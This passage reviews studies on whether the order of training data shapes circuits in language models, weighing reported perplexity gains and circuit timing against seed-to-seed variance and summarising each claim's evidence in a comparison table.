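Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, designed a curriculum around a circuit that lets a language model predict "7" when it has read "dax 7" and sees "dax" again. The researchers divide this into three operations. The model has to associate 7 with the word before it (binding), recognize that "dax" has appeared before (matching) and carry 7 forward as the prediction (transport). Their curriculum begins with text that exercises binding and matching together, then concentrates on matching.

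To isolate the effect of order, they trained a 160-million-parameter model on the same selected examples in three orders. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better.

| Order of the selected examples | Overall perplexity | Perplexity on web text | Loss on repeated-word predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and matching together, then matching | 7.669 | 41.42 | 0.692 |
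| Interleaved | 7.687 | 41.37 | 0.696 |
| Matching first | 7.702 | 41.28 | 0.703 |

The controls are well chosen, since all three runs used the same examples and one reversed the proposed order. But each order was run only once, and the effects are tiny. The proposed order's advantage over interleaving is ln(7.687/7.669), or about 0.0023 in loss. In the figures given earlier for models with 300 million parameters, two runs that differ only in seed typically differ by about 0.011, more than four times as much. Those figures come from another setup, but they suggest the result is compatible with chance. On web text, the ranking of the three orders was reversed.

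Chen and colleagues also compared the full curriculum with ordinary training from three initializations of a larger model. After 3 billion tokens, the curriculum lowered perplexity by 1.26%, 1.58% and 1.00%. A paired t-test gives p = 0.017, although three pairs are too few to check its assumptions. The gain in perplexity therefore looks more reliable than the effect in the fixed-sample test. The loss on repeated-word predictions, which is more closely related to the proposed circuit, improved in only two of the three runs for which its direction is listed.

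One pair of 1.5-billion-parameter runs continued to 100 billion tokens. The curriculum run finished with a perplexity of 12.503, against 12.558 for ordinary training, a difference in loss of 0.004. It was ahead at every late checkpoint, but successive checkpoints of two runs aren't independent, so a long lead doesn't provide the evidence that new seeds would.

The circuit measurements suggest a difference in timing. Matching appeared earlier in the curriculum run, while binding formed in both runs. When the researchers tracked a fixed set of attention heads, the curriculum's early advantage disappeared by the end. This is consistent with the curriculum making the same circuit develop sooner, but one run per condition can't establish even that.

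### Curricula placed inside the prompt

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, studied a different kind of ordering, within each prompt. They trained transformers on a mathematical task made from two simpler steps. Some networks saw examples of the separate steps before examples of the whole task, while others saw only examples of the whole task. The networks trained with the steps could solve some new combinations without further examples, and the researchers found that the two groups represented the task differently.

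The study used two seeds, too few to show that the internal differences exceed the run-to-run spread. The conditions differ in the content of the prompts as well as their order. The closest equivalent of a random-order baseline would use the same examples of the steps and the whole task, shuffled within each prompt.

### The claims compared

The verdicts below concern the evidence that data order changed a mechanism. A claim can fail this test and still describe a useful training method.

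| Claim | Runs per arm | Effect | Spread over seeds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with one task helps networks generalize (Bruijns and colleagues) | 100 and 100 | 100% against 22% succeed | 95% interval for balanced runs: 14% to 31% | Real effect, but uneven proportions may explain it |
| The same curriculum separates the tasks' circuits (Bruijns and colleagues) | 100 and 22 successful runs | Copy-last recovery through the feed-forward block: 89.3% against 0.1% | SD 23.8 and 0.2 points | Real difference between successful runs; order not separated from proportions |
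| Seeing few rule violations early changes how networks follow rules (Bruijns and colleagues) | 20 and 20 | Fewer violations after fine-tuning; more reliance on first-layer attention | Significant difference over seeds | Supported in a small synthetic task |
| Sorting text creates no new training phases (Elgaar and Amiri) | 3 per order at 14 million parameters | Same five states | Not enough runs to estimate it well | Similar overall course; circuits could still differ |
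| Sorting text prevents late saturation of the output layer (Elgaar and Amiri) | One shuffle; three seeds at the two smallest sizes | No late spike up to 160 million parameters | Unknown over shuffles | Plausible; PolyPythias could test it |
| Verb variety improves one kind of grammar (Elgaar and Amiri) | 1 per order in the published table | 8.8 points on average | Not given | Not established after a search through many tests |
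| Repeating an order helps networks learn addition (LeDoux) | 12 with a fixed order, 1 reshuffled | 11 of 12 succeed against 0 of 1 | Unknown for reshuffled runs | Plausible; needs more reshuffled runs |
| The order determines the main frequency in the weights (LeDoux) | 6 with the rule, 1 published frequency for a repeated random order | 101 in all six; 2,205 early in the random-order run | None among the six | Supported |
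| Teaching parts of a circuit in order improves a model (Chen and colleagues, same examples) | 1 per order | 0.0024 in loss | About 0.011 between two seeds in another setup | Compatible with chance |
| The full circuit curriculum lowers perplexity (Chen and colleagues) | 3 and 3 | 1.00% to 1.58% | SD of the gain 0.3 points | Probable early gain; effect on the circuit not established |
| Curricula inside the prompt change computations (Lee and colleagues) | 2 seeds | Different representations and better results on new combinations | Can't be estimated reliably | Too few runs to tell |
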